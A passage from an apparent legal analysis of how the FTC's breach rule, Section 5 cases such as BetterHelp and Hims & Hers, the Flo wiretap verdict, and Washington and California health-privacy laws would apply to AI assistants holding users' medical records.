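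OpenAI may have weakened this argument in July 2026, when it let ordinary chats draw on linked hospital records. Under the FTC's test, that ability counts even if the user has not linked any records. By inference, the pasted report may now be covered in ChatGPT, while the same report pasted into a chatbot with no health features probably is not.

An assistant's memory might include that a user has diabetes and takes metformin. The FTC considers a similar case, a health advice site where people log in and enter symptoms to get possible diagnoses. The site holds an electronic record of health information, but that record is not a personal health record if the user is its only source. It becomes one if the site also collects the user's location automatically.

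By that logic, ChatGPT's editable list of conditions and medications very likely qualifies, since it can combine hospital records with the user's own corrections. An isolated memory about diabetes in a general chatbot is a harder case. The chatbot may well have other sources, such as a linked calendar, but the company would again argue that the product is only tangentially about health. If the diagnosis came from the user rather than a hospital, the FTC would also rely more on its disputed view that the software company is itself a provider.

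Intermediaries such as b.well and HealthEx, which fetch the records, could fall under the rule in several ways. If the intermediary works for the assistant's maker, it is a "third party service provider" and must report a breach to the maker, which then notifies users. If it sends unsecured records to the assistant as a business in its own right, it is a "PHR related entity" and must notify users itself. If it also keeps a record that patients can manage, it may be a vendor. If it fetches records for a hospital, HIPAA applies to that work instead.

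The label depends on contracts that patients don't see, but one of these duties should apply in each case. The FTC prefers that people hear about a breach from a company they recognize. When the FTC can't separate a firm's work for an app from the firm's own use of the data, it treats the firm as a service provider.

### Which events count as a breach

If an assistant's linked records are a personal health record, a hack is the clearest case of a breach that must be reported. Someone who breaks in and copies readable records has acquired them without the patients' authorization, so the company must send notices. Encryption excuses the company only if the thief gets encrypted data without the key. An attacker who logs in with a stolen password sees the records just as the user does, so encrypting them in storage would not excuse the company from reporting the breach.

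The FTC also clearly counts giving records to an advertiser without permission as a breach. Both GoodRx and Premom involved this conduct, and the amended definition covers it. Even if a company breaks no explicit promise, the FTC considers the disclosure unauthorized when the company fails to mention the sharing and does not get users' express consent. A sentence deep in a privacy policy does not count as permission either.

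Companies can still share health data with contractors without asking users each time. The FTC accepts disclosures to a service provider, such as a cloud host, under three conditions: the service can't function without the disclosure or the user has requested the help, the contract forbids other uses, and the privacy notice clearly explains the purpose. These are the conditions to check when an OpenAI agent texts a health answer through the messaging company Linq.

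An AI company with its own advertising business could also use health data to choose which ads a person sees without giving the data to any advertiser. GoodRx and Premom both sent data to other companies, so their cases don't settle whether this would be a breach. The company would be putting information it already has to a new use, and the FTC has said only that a breach "could include unauthorized uses," depending on the facts.

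Whether staff access counts as a breach depends on what the employee does and what the company has told its users. If an employee without permission opens a patient's record by mistake and logs off without reading it, the FTC does not consider it a breach, but it does if the employee reads or shares the record. HIPAA has an exception for some good-faith mistakes by staff. Companies asked the FTC to add similar exceptions to its breach rule, and it refused.

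Snooping by an unauthorized employee is therefore clearly a breach. It is less certain whether the same is true when a contractor reads conversations to look for abuse. The access is probably authorized if the company has clearly told users that people may review their chats, but it could be a breach if the company has promised that nobody will read conversations about medical records. This follows from the FTC's general test, which is whether a use matches the company's disclosures and users' reasonable expectations, but the agency has not given an example like it.

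The least settled case is when a company trains an AI model on data it promised not to use. In explaining the 2024 rule, the FTC said there "may be" a breach when a company obtains data for one purpose and later uses it for another that the person did not authorize. Training on conversations that used connected records would fit this description, because OpenAI promised in July not to do so. If OpenAI changed its terms in November and then trained on the patient's August conversation about the 6.8 percent result, the FTC could argue that the patient never authorized that use. OpenAI has not said whether it trains on earlier conversations after changing its terms.

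The counterargument is that there was no "acquisition," because OpenAI already had the conversation. Some commenters had asked the FTC to add this kind of misuse to the definition, but the agency discussed it only in the explanation and left it out of the rule's text. The notice would also be odd to write, since there would be no outside recipient of the data to name. A court might well decide that this is a broken promise, which Section 5 covers, rather than a breach. For conversations after November 19, OpenAI's position is stronger if it clearly told users about the change and gave them a real choice.

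### What the rule leaves out

The FTC says "the only obligation the Rule imposes is to notify." The rule does not limit what health information a company may collect, how long the company may keep it, or what the company may do with it if users have agreed. Commenters asked for a ban on targeted advertising based on health data and for mandatory deletion. The FTC replied that the rule covers breach notification, not privacy in general.

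The rule also sets no security standard comparable to HIPAA's. The FTC says it expects companies that hold health records to take reasonable security measures, but poor security alone does not violate this rule. A company that leaves records unencrypted and is hacked still complies if it sends every required notice on time.

The cost of notifying people gives companies some indirect incentive to protect health data better. FTC staff estimated it at about $11.87 per record, so a breach affecting a million users could cost nearly $12 million, about eight times GoodRx's penalty. A company can avoid that expense by encrypting records, removing identifiers or holding less data.

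But having to report a breach also gives a company a reason to decide that none took place. A company that has been hacked usually knows that something has gone wrong, whereas one that shared data on purpose has to conclude that its own decision was unauthorized and then tell its customers, the FTC and perhaps the press. GoodRx did not do this even after the consumer watchdog exposed its practices.

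The strict requirements on GoodRx, including the advertising ban and the privacy program, come from its settlement and bind only GoodRx. The notification rule does not impose them on the maker of an assistant. If the maker clearly asks users for permission to share their diagnoses with advertisers, and they agree, the rule does not require it to report the sharing.

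## BetterHelp and Hims & Hers: how the FTC enforces privacy promises

A company can report every breach on time and still mislead people about what it does with their health data. The FTC's main tool against such deception is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in most kinds of business. That wording, added by Congress in 1938, does not mention health or privacy. The FTC has applied it to health apps one company at a time, mostly through settlements, so judges have had few chances to rule on the agency's interpretation. Its 2026 suit against the telehealth company Hims & Hers may lead to such a ruling.

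### Deception and unfairness

The FTC set out its test for deception in 1983, and courts generally follow it. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and if it is "material," meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. It presumes that explicit claims are material, because companies make them to win customers.

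Unfairness has a separate test, which Congress wrote into the FTC Act in 1994 and which applies even if the company made no promises. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury.

A company that promises never to share a diagnosis and then sends it to an advertiser has deceived its users. If the company never mentioned sharing, the FTC would have a harder time showing deception and might argue instead that the transfer was unfair. The agency often alleges both, as it did against BetterHelp.

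### BetterHelp: promises to people seeking therapy

BetterHelp is a California company that sells online counseling, which cost $60 to $90 a week at the time. It also ran services for particular groups, including Christians, teenagers and LGBTQ people. New customers filled out a questionnaire that asked, for example, whether they had had suicidal thoughts or were taking medication.

According to the FTC, BetterHelp promised at several points during signup to use or disclose these answers only for limited purposes such as counseling. In a blog post on the case, FTC attorney Lesley Fair wrote that the company told people considering some of its specialized services that their email addresses would be "kept strictly private." Fair also wrote that BetterHelp shared the health information of over 7 million people.

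The FTC alleged that BetterHelp gave customers' email addresses, IP addresses and information from the questionnaire to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest. BetterHelp told Facebook which people had previously been in therapy, so that Facebook could find similar users and show them BetterHelp's ads. This brought in tens of thousands of paying customers. An email address on a list of therapy patients reveals something about its owner's health, even though the address alone is not medical information. BetterHelp set no limits on what the platforms could do with the data, and when journalists reported the sharing in 2020, the company falsely denied it.

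These facts easily meet the deception test. BetterHelp made explicit promises, and people deciding whether to describe their suicidal thoughts to a website would plausibly care whether Facebook found out. The FTC also objected to a claim about HIPAA. Its *BetterHelp Analysis to Aid Public Comment* explains that customer service staff had told people they could see BetterHelp's "HIPAA certification" on its web pages, although no government agency or other outside body had reviewed the company's practices.

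The first two of the complaint's eight counts alleged that BetterHelp acted unfairly by failing to get customers' "affirmative express consent" before collecting, using and disclosing their health information, and by failing to take reasonable measures to protect it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini called the theory about protective measures novel in *FTC Announces Settlement with BetterHelp* (2023). The FTC alleged that BetterHelp lacked written privacy standards and did not properly train and supervise its staff, and that these failures led to the disclosures to advertisers.

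BetterHelp settled in March 2023 without admitting wrongdoing. In a statement quoted in Axios' *FTC order bars BetterHelp from sharing data with social media platforms* (2023), the company said it understood "the FTC's desire to set new precedents around consumer marketing." It agreed to pay $7.8 million for partial refunds to people who had signed up and paid between August 2017 and December 2020. This was the first FTC action to return money to consumers whose health data a company had compromised. The $7.8 million came to about $1.10 for each person whose information BetterHelp had shared, although only paying customers were eligible for refunds.

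The FTC reported that its commissioners finalized the order by a 3–0 vote after reading 123 public comments. The order bars BetterHelp from sharing health data for advertising, or sharing personal information to show ads to people who previously visited its site. BetterHelp needs express consent before disclosing personal information to certain outside companies for any purpose. It must also run a privacy program, limit how long it keeps data, and tell the companies that received the data to delete it. Each violation could bring a fine of up to $50,120, even though the same conduct would not have led to one before the order.

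### Hims & Hers: the alleged data flows

Hims & Hers Health, usually called Hims, sells prescriptions online for conditions such as hair loss, erectile dysfunction, obesity and depression. It passes customers' answers to contracted doctors and nurse practitioners, who decide whether to prescribe, and sends the prescriptions to partner pharmacies. It has about 2.6 million subscribers, according to Claims Journal's *Hims Seeks Dismissal of FTC Suit Over User Data, Subscriptions* (2026).

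The FTC sued Hims in federal court in San Francisco on July 29, 2026, together with Utah and California, which is represented by Los Angeles County's lawyers. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction* (2026), Hims told customers on its homepage until at least late August 2023 that their records were "only accessed by the medical providers managing your care." Hims also advertised a "100% online, private, and secure process" and paid social media influencers, some of whom called the service "discreet."

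The original public version of the complaint blacked out most of the numbers. In an unredacted version dated August 18, the FTC (2026) alleges that Hims uploaded about 14 million email addresses to Meta between September 2020 and June 2023. Meta matched about 10 million of them to accounts on its services. Hims used the lists to target its ads and find other people who resembled its customers.

Hims named some of these lists after the condition that the people on them wanted treated, such as "All Time Hims ED Purchasers" (ED is erectile dysfunction). It gave other lists code names, such as "Apollo" for mental health and "Zeus" for erectile dysfunction, but the FTC says Hims told Meta what the codes meant. In internal messages, Meta's employees wrote the condition's abbreviation next to the code.

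Hims also installed Meta's tracking tools, which sent Meta a report when someone created an account or submitted a medical form. The FTC counts about 8 million of these reports, which combined identifiers such as an email address with the treatment the person was seeking. Hims sent Snap similar customer lists and placed trackers from Google, Microsoft, TikTok, Reddit and other companies on its website. The FTC alleges that Hims shared health information with advertising platforms until at least May 2024.

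### The billing claims and the laws behind each count

Much of the case concerns how Hims sold and billed for treatment rather than privacy. Hims advertised free consultations, and customers finished its medical form by pressing a button labeled "Pay $0 today." The FTC alleges that most of them never got to discuss their treatment with anyone. Pressing the button committed them to buy whatever the provider prescribed, and Hims often charged them before they knew what it was. One customer answered that they were open to medication but wanted more information, then discovered that Hims had charged them $147 for three months of the antidepressant Lexapro.

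Canceling was also difficult, according to the complaint. Starting in 2023, most customers who wanted to cancel online had to click "Add/remove items from order," uncheck their medication, find the cancel button that then appeared, and answer three to ten survey questions.

These claims rely mainly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) of 2010. Before charging someone for an online subscription that continues until they cancel, a seller must clearly disclose the material terms and get the customer's informed consent. It must also offer a simple way to stop the charges.

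In November, five more states joined the suit, and their amended complaint raised the number of counts from nine to sixteen (Rijo, 2026, *Hims & Hers faces seven states*).

| Law | Counts | Who is suing | Main allegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | 3 | FTC | False privacy claims; failure to disclose sharing with advertising platforms; misleading claims about consultations and charges |
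| ROSCA | 3 | FTC and, since November, every state except Utah | Undisclosed terms; charges without informed consent; no simple way to cancel |
| California's False Advertising Law and Unfair Competition Law | 2 | California | False advertising; unlawful and unfair practices, including invasion of privacy |
| Utah's Consumer Sales Practices Act | 1 | Utah | Deception about privacy, consultations and billing |
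| Consumer protection laws of the five new states | 7 | Arizona, Florida, Nebraska, Ohio and Wisconsin | Deception; in Florida, also unfair sharing of health data; in Ohio, also misuse of the word "free" |

In its own privacy counts against Hims under Section 5, the FTC alleges only deception. It did not repeat the unfairness theories it used against BetterHelp or invoke the breach notification rule it had applied to GoodRx. But it did include the data sharing in one of the ROSCA counts, arguing that if a company gives health information to advertisers, that is a material term it must disclose before taking a customer's card number. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) describes the case as an attempt to expand what qualifies as a material term.

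### The company's defense and the state of the case

Hims calls the claims "baseless" and says the FTC disregarded evidence the company supplied during a nearly three-year investigation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *FTC sues Hims & Hers over data privacy, billing practices*. On October 22, the company asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the FTC "cannot manufacture deception by ignoring what H&H told consumers," because the company's privacy policy explicitly discloses that it might share client information with advertisers. It also argued that the FTC had misapplied ROSCA, because Hims subscriptions are one-year contracts that customers pay monthly and must actively renew.

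The argument about the privacy policy matters beyond Hims because most technology companies disclose a great deal in policies that few people read. The FTC has long held that fine print does not correct a misleading headline. The federal appeals court whose decisions bind the San Francisco court held similarly in *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* in 2006 that a mailing's overall impression could deceive people even though its small print was accurate. The Hims homepage, which named medical providers as the only people with access, is therefore hard to defend. Hims has a better argument about "discreet," which customers could take to mean plain packaging.

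The plaintiffs filed their amended complaint on November 10, after Hims had asked the court to dismiss the case. An amended complaint normally replaces the original, so Hims will probably have to address its motion to the new version. Judge Vince Chhabria had scheduled a hearing on the first motion for January 7, 2027. If he lets the case proceed, he will not have ruled that the allegations are true, because judges generally assume they are at this stage. The FTC still listed the case as pending in early December.

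### Where Section 5 falls short

The FTC usually acts late. According to the agency, Hims was building advertising audiences from customers' email addresses in March 2020. The FTC sent the company a formal demand for information in October 2023 and sued in July 2026, more than two years after the last sharing it specifically dates. A court can order Hims to stop, but it cannot undo what Meta's employees have already learned about who bought treatment for erectile dysfunction.

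Refunds are also hard for the FTC to obtain. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the section of the FTC Act that lets the agency seek court injunctions does not let it seek refunds. To get refunds for a violation of Section 5 alone, the FTC must now win an order in its own administrative proceeding, then show in court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The FTC did not have to go through this process with BetterHelp because the company agreed to pay refunds.

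This helps explain the ROSCA counts. The law treats a ROSCA violation as a violation of an FTC rule, which lets the agency ask a court directly for refunds. The agency generally has to sue within three years. Unless Hims agreed to extend that deadline, the FTC's claim for money would reach back only to late July 2023, after the 14 million uploads to Meta had ended in June 2023. California and Utah can also seek fines under their own laws. California's fines run up to $2,500 per violation, which could produce a large total in a case with so many customers.

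Deception claims are harder to bring against companies that promise little privacy. In Perrone (2026), *Telehealth companies keep exposing their customers' medical data*, the privacy lawyer Andrew Crawford notes that some telehealth sites explicitly reserve the right to sell data about users' sex lives. The FTC would struggle to call that deceptive unless the company said something different elsewhere. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports told Perrone that there is no clear federal law against this, only "a body of soft law and settled cases" that many companies may not know about.

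Since 2004, the FTC has treated it as unfair for a company to collect data under a strong privacy promise and change the promise later. That year it settled with Gateway Learning, the company behind the Hooked on Phonics reading program. Gateway had promised not to share customers' information, then revised its policy and applied the new version to information it already had. In 2023 the agency made the same allegation against the DNA testing company 1Health.io, also known as Vitagene, which had widened the range of companies that could receive customers' data and had not notified people who had already sent in samples. 1Health.io agreed to pay $75,000. Both cases ended in settlements, so they show what the FTC believes the law requires, but a court could still disagree.

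### Unfairness without a promise

A company that promises little about privacy may still face an FTC claim of unfairness, which doesn't require a broken promise. The FTC's counts against BetterHelp support this. WilmerHale's *FTC Continues Enforcement Focus on the Use and Disclosure of Health Information* (2023) concludes that the agency apparently expects every company to get express consent for health data, however open it has been about its practices. The law firm adds that these theories weren't tested in court because the cases settled.

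If a company that had made no privacy promises sent advertisers a list of users with diabetes, the FTC would first have to show substantial injury. Someone who loses a job over the disclosure has clearly been injured, but most people on the list could not point to a specific loss. For them, the FTC would have to argue that exposing a diagnosis is itself an injury. In 2024 a federal judge in Idaho let the agency pursue a similar theory against Kochava, a company that sells location data from phones, so the argument is credible but far from settled.

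Whether people could reasonably have avoided the injury depends heavily on what the company told them. If it did not mention the sharing, they had no reason to leave. If it mentioned the sharing deep in a long policy, the FTC can argue that reasonable people do not read such policies. But if the company asked on a separate screen, "May we share your diagnosis with advertisers?", and users could decline without losing the service, they could easily have avoided the injury. The company could also point to benefits, such as a free product that advertising pays for.

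The FTC's unfairness authority probably covers companies that share health data without telling users or disclose it only in fine print. It is much weaker against a company that asks openly and gets consent, even if many users tap "agree" without thinking. HIPAA is stricter on this point, because a hospital generally cannot refuse to treat patients who won't authorize the sale of their data.

The FTC's ROSCA argument could help close part of this gap, since a seller can fail to disclose a material term without lying about it. If Judge Chhabria accepts the argument, a company that sells subscriptions would have to tell customers about such sharing before taking their payment details. This requirement could apply to paid AI assistant plans. It would not help people on free plans, and it would be harder to apply to someone who subscribed in 2024 and connected their hospital records two years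 later.

### Three things an assistant maker might do

There is no evidence that OpenAI uses health information to choose which ads ChatGPT users see. If it began doing so with the synced hospital records, or with an August conversation about them, it would break an explicit promise, so the case would be simple.

The FTC would have a harder case over conversations since November 19, which OpenAI's promise no longer expressly covers. It could make a decent argument that the omission is misleading, because a reasonable person who reads that the company won't use medical records to target ads would assume this includes a chat in which ChatGPT repeats their hemoglobin A1c of 6.8 percent. OpenAI could answer that its notice distinguishes between records and conversations.

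To argue unfairness, the FTC could cite the BetterHelp count on consent, which covered using health information as well as disclosing it. OpenAI would reply that the injury is smaller because its advertisers never received anyone's data. This is only partly true, because an advertiser that asks to reach people with diabetes can guess that anyone who clicks on its ad has diabetes.

OpenAI has already weakened its July promise about training. A company may generally change its terms for new conversations if it tells people clearly and doesn't mislead them about their options. A notice that only careful readers would find might not be enough, particularly since users connected their hospitals under the earlier promise.

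If OpenAI trained on the patient's August conversation without asking first, the FTC could call the July promise deceptive because OpenAI had broken it, or call the retroactive change unfair, as in the Gateway and 1Health.io cases. The BetterHelp case adds a little support. According to Wyrick Robbins' *Consent Horizon BetterHelp to Pay $7.8 Million to Settle FTC Claims*, the FTC objected to the use of customers' health information for other companies' own research and improvement. Training a company's own model is a similar purpose, but it doesn't involve sharing the data with anyone else.

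OpenAI would probably argue that users could have opted out and that better health answers benefit everyone. The first point is weak for old conversations if users didn't know the rule had changed. If a company has already trained on users' data, the FTC can also seek deletion of the resulting models. A 2021 settlement required the photo app Everalbum to delete the facial recognition models and algorithms it had built with users' photos. But the maker of a large general model would have far more reason than Everalbum to fight such a demand.

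Of these situations, the FTC is most familiar with companies overstating their security. A company that falsely claims to encrypt medical records in a particular way has deceived users even if nobody steals the data. Zoom, the video-calling company, had advertised end-to-end encryption while keeping keys that could have given it access to customers' meetings. It settled with the FTC in 2020 and paid nothing. A company that displayed a false HIPAA seal on its consumer chatbot would be doing what the FTC accused GoodRx and BetterHelp of doing. OpenAI avoids this problem by telling users that HIPAA does not apply.

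Poor security can also count as an unfair practice, even if the company promised nothing about it. A federal appeals court accepted the FTC's power to bring such cases in 2015, in a suit against the hotel company Wyndham. Three years later, another appeals court threw out an FTC order against the medical laboratory LabMD because it required "reasonable" security without specifying what the lab had to do. The FTC can therefore act against an AI assistant maker with careless security, but its orders must be specific, and no rule like HIPAA's Security Rule lists the requirements for the company in advance.

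### The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC is already investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The investigation began that summer, and the agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

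Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. According to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), the agency is using its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

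It is not publicly known whether the FTC has asked about medical records. A request for privacy policies could easily include OpenAI's Health Privacy Notice, but the reported focus on safety incidents suggests that health data is not the main subject. The demands are not accusations, and the FTC may close the investigation without bringing a case. Hims received its formal demand in October 2023, and the same interval between demand and suit would put a suit against an AI company in 2029.

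## Flo Health and state privacy laws: what users and states can enforce

A user whose diagnosis reaches an advertiser cannot sue under HIPAA, the FTC's breach rule or Section 5. Some state laws do let people sue, occasionally for far more than the FTC has collected. Users of the period-tracking app Flo won a jury verdict under one of these laws in 2025. The FTC had settled with Flo four years earlier without collecting any money.

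### From the FTC to a jury

Flo asked women about their periods, sex lives and pregnancies and promised to keep the answers private. Its app also included software development kits (SDKs) from Facebook, Google and other companies. An SDK is ready-made code that developers add to an app, for example to count how many people use a feature. Flo gave descriptive names to the actions it counted. When a user entered the week of her pregnancy, the app logged an event called "R_PREGNANCY_WEEK_CHOSEN," which Facebook's SDK sent to Facebook.

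The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2019 that Flo was sharing users' health information, and in January 2021 the FTC announced a settlement over Flo's broken privacy promises. Flo had to notify its users, get their consent before sharing health information again, tell the recipients to destroy the data they had, and submit to an outside review. It admitted no wrongdoing. Two commissioners argued that the FTC should also have applied its breach notification rule, which it first used two years later, against GoodRx.

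Users filed a class action in 2021 against Flo, Google, Facebook's owner Meta and the analytics company Flurry, among others. Flurry settled first, Google settled two weeks before the trial began in July 2025, and Flo settled during it, leaving only Meta. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (2025), the jury took about three hours to find unanimously that Meta had violated California's wiretap law.

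Google agreed to pay $48 million and Flo $8 million, according to The Record's *Google, period-tracking app to pay combined $56 million to settle privacy claims*. Flurry's share brought the total to $59.5 million. On October 29, 2026, the judge said he would give final approval, but he cut the lawyers' $19 million fee request by 5 percent and complained that they were taking money from consumers, Law360 reported in *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Flo App’s $56 Million Privacy Settlement Gets Early Nod* (2026) puts the class at roughly 12 million people. That is about $5 per person before fees, though only people who filed a claim will be paid.

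Meta could owe much more. California's wiretap law sets damages at $5,000 per violation, and in September 2025 a lawyer for the users estimated that 1.6 million people could claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025). At one violation each, that would be $8 billion. In August 2026, Dinzeo and Swift reported that the bill could reach $6 billion, in *Meta's litigation bill mounts; next legal hit could reach $6 billion* (2026).

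Meta calls the claims false and was preparing an appeal by September 2025 (Grande, 2025, *Meta Set To Appeal Flo Privacy Verdict As Users Seek Billions*). It may well get the amount reduced even if the verdict stands. In a 2022 case about unwanted phone calls, the federal appeals court that covers California held that a total award can be unconstitutionally large even when the law fixes the amount for each violation.

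### Why the wiretap claim worked

The jury decided the case under section 632 of the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1967 law. The section forbids intentionally using an electronic device to eavesdrop on or record a confidential communication without the consent of everyone taking part. Legislators were thinking of hidden microphones and tapped telephones, so Meta could easily argue that the law did not apply to an app.

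New users of Flo had to answer a short survey that began "How can we help you?" Early versions offered two answers, "I want to get pregnant" and "I just want to track my cycle." When a user tapped "Next," Meta's code began recording the answer as the app processed it. Meta argued that it had received only a separate, secondhand message from Flo, but Judge James Donato disagreed because the evidence showed Meta's own code capturing the user's choice in real time.

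Meta also argued that computer code is not a "device." The judge replied that the legislature had not tied the law to any particular technology, and that the user's phone would count even if the law required a physical object.

Meta disputed intent by pointing out that its terms forbade developers to send it health information. But a Meta privacy manager testified that he had known since 2016 that developers might be sending it anyway. Meta could have blocked such data but did not do so until several months after February 2019, when the period covered by the case ended. The jury could therefore give the ban little weight.

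Meta's last defense was consent. The three women representing the class also used Facebook, which disclosed in its policy that app developers could send it information about "how you use their services." Donato found that the jury could conclude that a reasonable person reading that sentence would not think they were agreeing to the recording of their answers about menstruation.

Under California law, the violation is complete when the recording happens, and the users did not have to prove actual damages to claim the $5,000. This makes the law much more attractive to plaintiffs' lawyers than most privacy statutes.

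Other judges are less comfortable applying California's wiretap law to the internet. In October 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria, who is also hearing the Hims & Hers case, threw out a wiretap suit over a health care provider's use of Meta's tracker and called the law a "mess from the get-go," as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Privacy Suits Under California Wiretap Law Stand on Shaky Ground*. But a federal judge has since certified four classes of Facebook users who say Meta collected their health information from providers' websites, according to Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit*.

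### What the claim would need against an assistant

Flo's users were communicating with Flo, and Meta listened in. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a blood test is communicating with OpenAI, which has to receive the question to answer it. This makes a wiretap claim against OpenAI itself much harder.

Another part of the law, section 631, covers people who read messages in transit, and it does not apply to the participants in a conversation. Privacy World (2025) gives the example of a phone order to Domino's, in which neither the caller nor the pizza chain would be liable for "intercepting" the other. Section 632 is stricter and bars even a participant from secretly recording a confidential call. The California Supreme Court applied it in 2006 to a brokerage firm that had recorded its clients. But ChatGPT displays a list of past conversations, so users can hardly say they didn't know it was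 keeping them. Knowing Machines' *P.M. v. OpenAI* describes an early suit in which users argued that OpenAI was wiretapping them by collecting what they typed into ChatGPT. That argument has to overcome both the exemption for participants and the visible chat history.

A claim involving an outsider would be stronger, and advertising trackers are the closest parallel to Flo. In a *Class Action Complaint* (2026) filed on May 13 in federal court in San Diego, Amargo Couture alleges that OpenAI passed queries typed into ChatGPT's website to Meta and Google. She wants to represent everyone in the United States who has entered a query there. If she proves that the trackers captured the content of questions, her case would closely resemble the one against Meta. She is suing the company that allegedly installed the trackers, but Section 631 also covers those who help an eavesdropper.

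Human reviewers could also count as outsiders. Two ChatGPT users sued in September 2026, alleging that reviewers at outside companies read millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI could reply that these companies work for it and are effectively part of the company the user chose to write to.

Courts have split over that reply in cases about AI that handles customers' phone calls. Some ask whether the vendor is just an extension of its client, like a tape recorder. Others ask whether the vendor could use the conversations for its own benefit, even if it never has. Goodwin (2025) reports that a judge applied this "capability test" to Google's call center software and let the case proceed. A court did the same in a case against ConverseNow, whose AI voice assistant takes orders for Domino's.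 Holland & Knight (2026) describe a similar ruling in November 2025 against Invoca, which analyzes its clients' calls.

The capability test matters most when a patient does not know which AI company is involved. If an insurer puts its own name on a chatbot that runs on another company's model, the patient thinks they are writing to the insurer. The model's maker could then be the outsider, particularly if it can train on the conversation.

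Consent is the other obstacle. In August 2026 OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss a privacy suit, arguing that the plaintiff had "consented to OpenAI's terms of use and privacy policy" and that OpenAI had told users there that it might disclose their prompts to third parties (MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026). A similar defense worked for Meta that September, when a judge dismissed a suit over voice recordings because the user had agreed at signup to Meta's use of his data (Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*).

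But users cannot agree to terms they had no fair chance to notice. In August a judge refused to enforce a clause in the terms of Grok, xAI's chatbot, that would have moved a user's privacy suit to Texas. The user had not received reasonably conspicuous notice of the clause on the signup and chat screens, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. For connected medical records, OpenAI's more specific promises should also count in deciding what users agreed to. A general sentence about third parties is poor evidence that someone agreed to let Meta see their questions about a biopsy.

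### Washington's My Health My Data Act

Wiretap law deals with how a company obtains a conversation, while Washington's My Health My Data Act also restricts what the company does with it afterward. The legislature passed the act in 2023, the year after the Supreme Court ended the federal right to abortion, and most of it took effect in March 2024.

Washington's My Health My Data Act applies to organizations that do business in Washington or aim products at people there, and that decide why and how to process health data. It covers nonprofits and sets no minimum size or revenue. Paul Hastings explains that the act was meant to supplement HIPAA. It protects Washington residents, and Orrick's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington’s My Health My Data Act* (2025) points out that it also protects other people whose data a company collects in the state.

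"Consumer health data" means personal information that can be linked to someone and that identifies their past, present or future physical or mental health. This includes diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, as well as conclusions a company draws from other information, such as a pregnancy that a store infers from someone's purchases. The act exempts records that HIPAA protects, such as the hospital's copy of a blood test, but covers the copy in ChatGPT. Unlike OpenAI's training rules, it treats a synced record, a pasted PDF and an ordinary chat about either the same way.

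The company must publish a separate privacy policy for health data. It may collect the data only with the person's consent for a stated purpose, or as far as necessary to provide something the person has asked for. Sharing the data requires separate consent, unless the requested service depends on it. Consent must be opt-in, and agreeing to general terms of use does not count.

A company may sell the data only with a signed authorization that names the buyer, describes the data and its intended use, and expires after a year. The company may not refuse service to people who don't sign. "Selling" includes exchanging data for anything valuable, not just money, so giving an ad platform customer lists in return for better advertising could count as a sale.

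People can also ask which outside companies received their data, withdraw their consent, and have the data deleted. When someone requests deletion, the company must notify everyone it shared the data with, and they must delete it too. The company has up to six months to delete the data from its backups.

These rules are directly relevant to OpenAI's change of November 19 because the act defines "collect" to include retaining, inferring and otherwise processing data, which very likely covers training a model. If so, OpenAI would need Washington users to opt in before it trained on their conversations about medical records. A setting that allows training until the user switches it off would not be enough. OpenAI could argue that training is necessary for the service, but people who opt out still get the service. It would have a better argument if it removed identifying details first, because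 the act does not cover properly de-identified data.

Washington's attorney general can enforce the act, and individuals can sue through the state's Consumer Protection Act. According to Proskauer (2025), individuals can recover actual damages and attorney's fees, and a court may triple the damages. But they must show an injury to their "business or property," and embarrassment or distress does not qualify. A person who learned that an AI company had shared their diabetes diagnosis might have a clear violation but no loss to sue over. Washington's rules are much stricter than California's wiretap law, but a plaintiff suing under the California law can get $5,000 without proving any loss.

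A Washington resident named Maxwell filed the first private suit under the act on February 10, 2025, against Amazon. She alleged that Amazon's SDKs in apps such as OfferUp and the Weather Channel had collected users' locations, which could reveal visits to clinics, and that Amazon had profited from the data. Her complaint depends on treating location as health data, which is one of the act's more contestable applications, whereas a suit over a hospital record would not have that difficulty.

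### California's medical confidentiality act

California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act of 1981, which predates HIPAA, binds doctors, hospitals and insurers, and the legislature has extended it to some technology companies. Since 2014, a business that offers consumers software "designed to maintain medical information" has counted as a health care provider if the software makes that information available to the person or their doctor. The software's purpose must be to let people manage their information, or to help diagnose, treat or manage a medical condition.

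If this provision covers an assistant connected to medical records, the company behind it has many of a doctor's confidentiality duties. Without express authorization, it could not use or share medical information for purposes unnecessary to the patient's care, which would probably rule out training on that information by default. If the company negligently released the records, each patient could sue for $1,000 without proving a loss. But in 2014 a California appeals court dismissed a suit over a stolen computer that held the records of about four million patients, because nobody had alleged that anyone looked at them.

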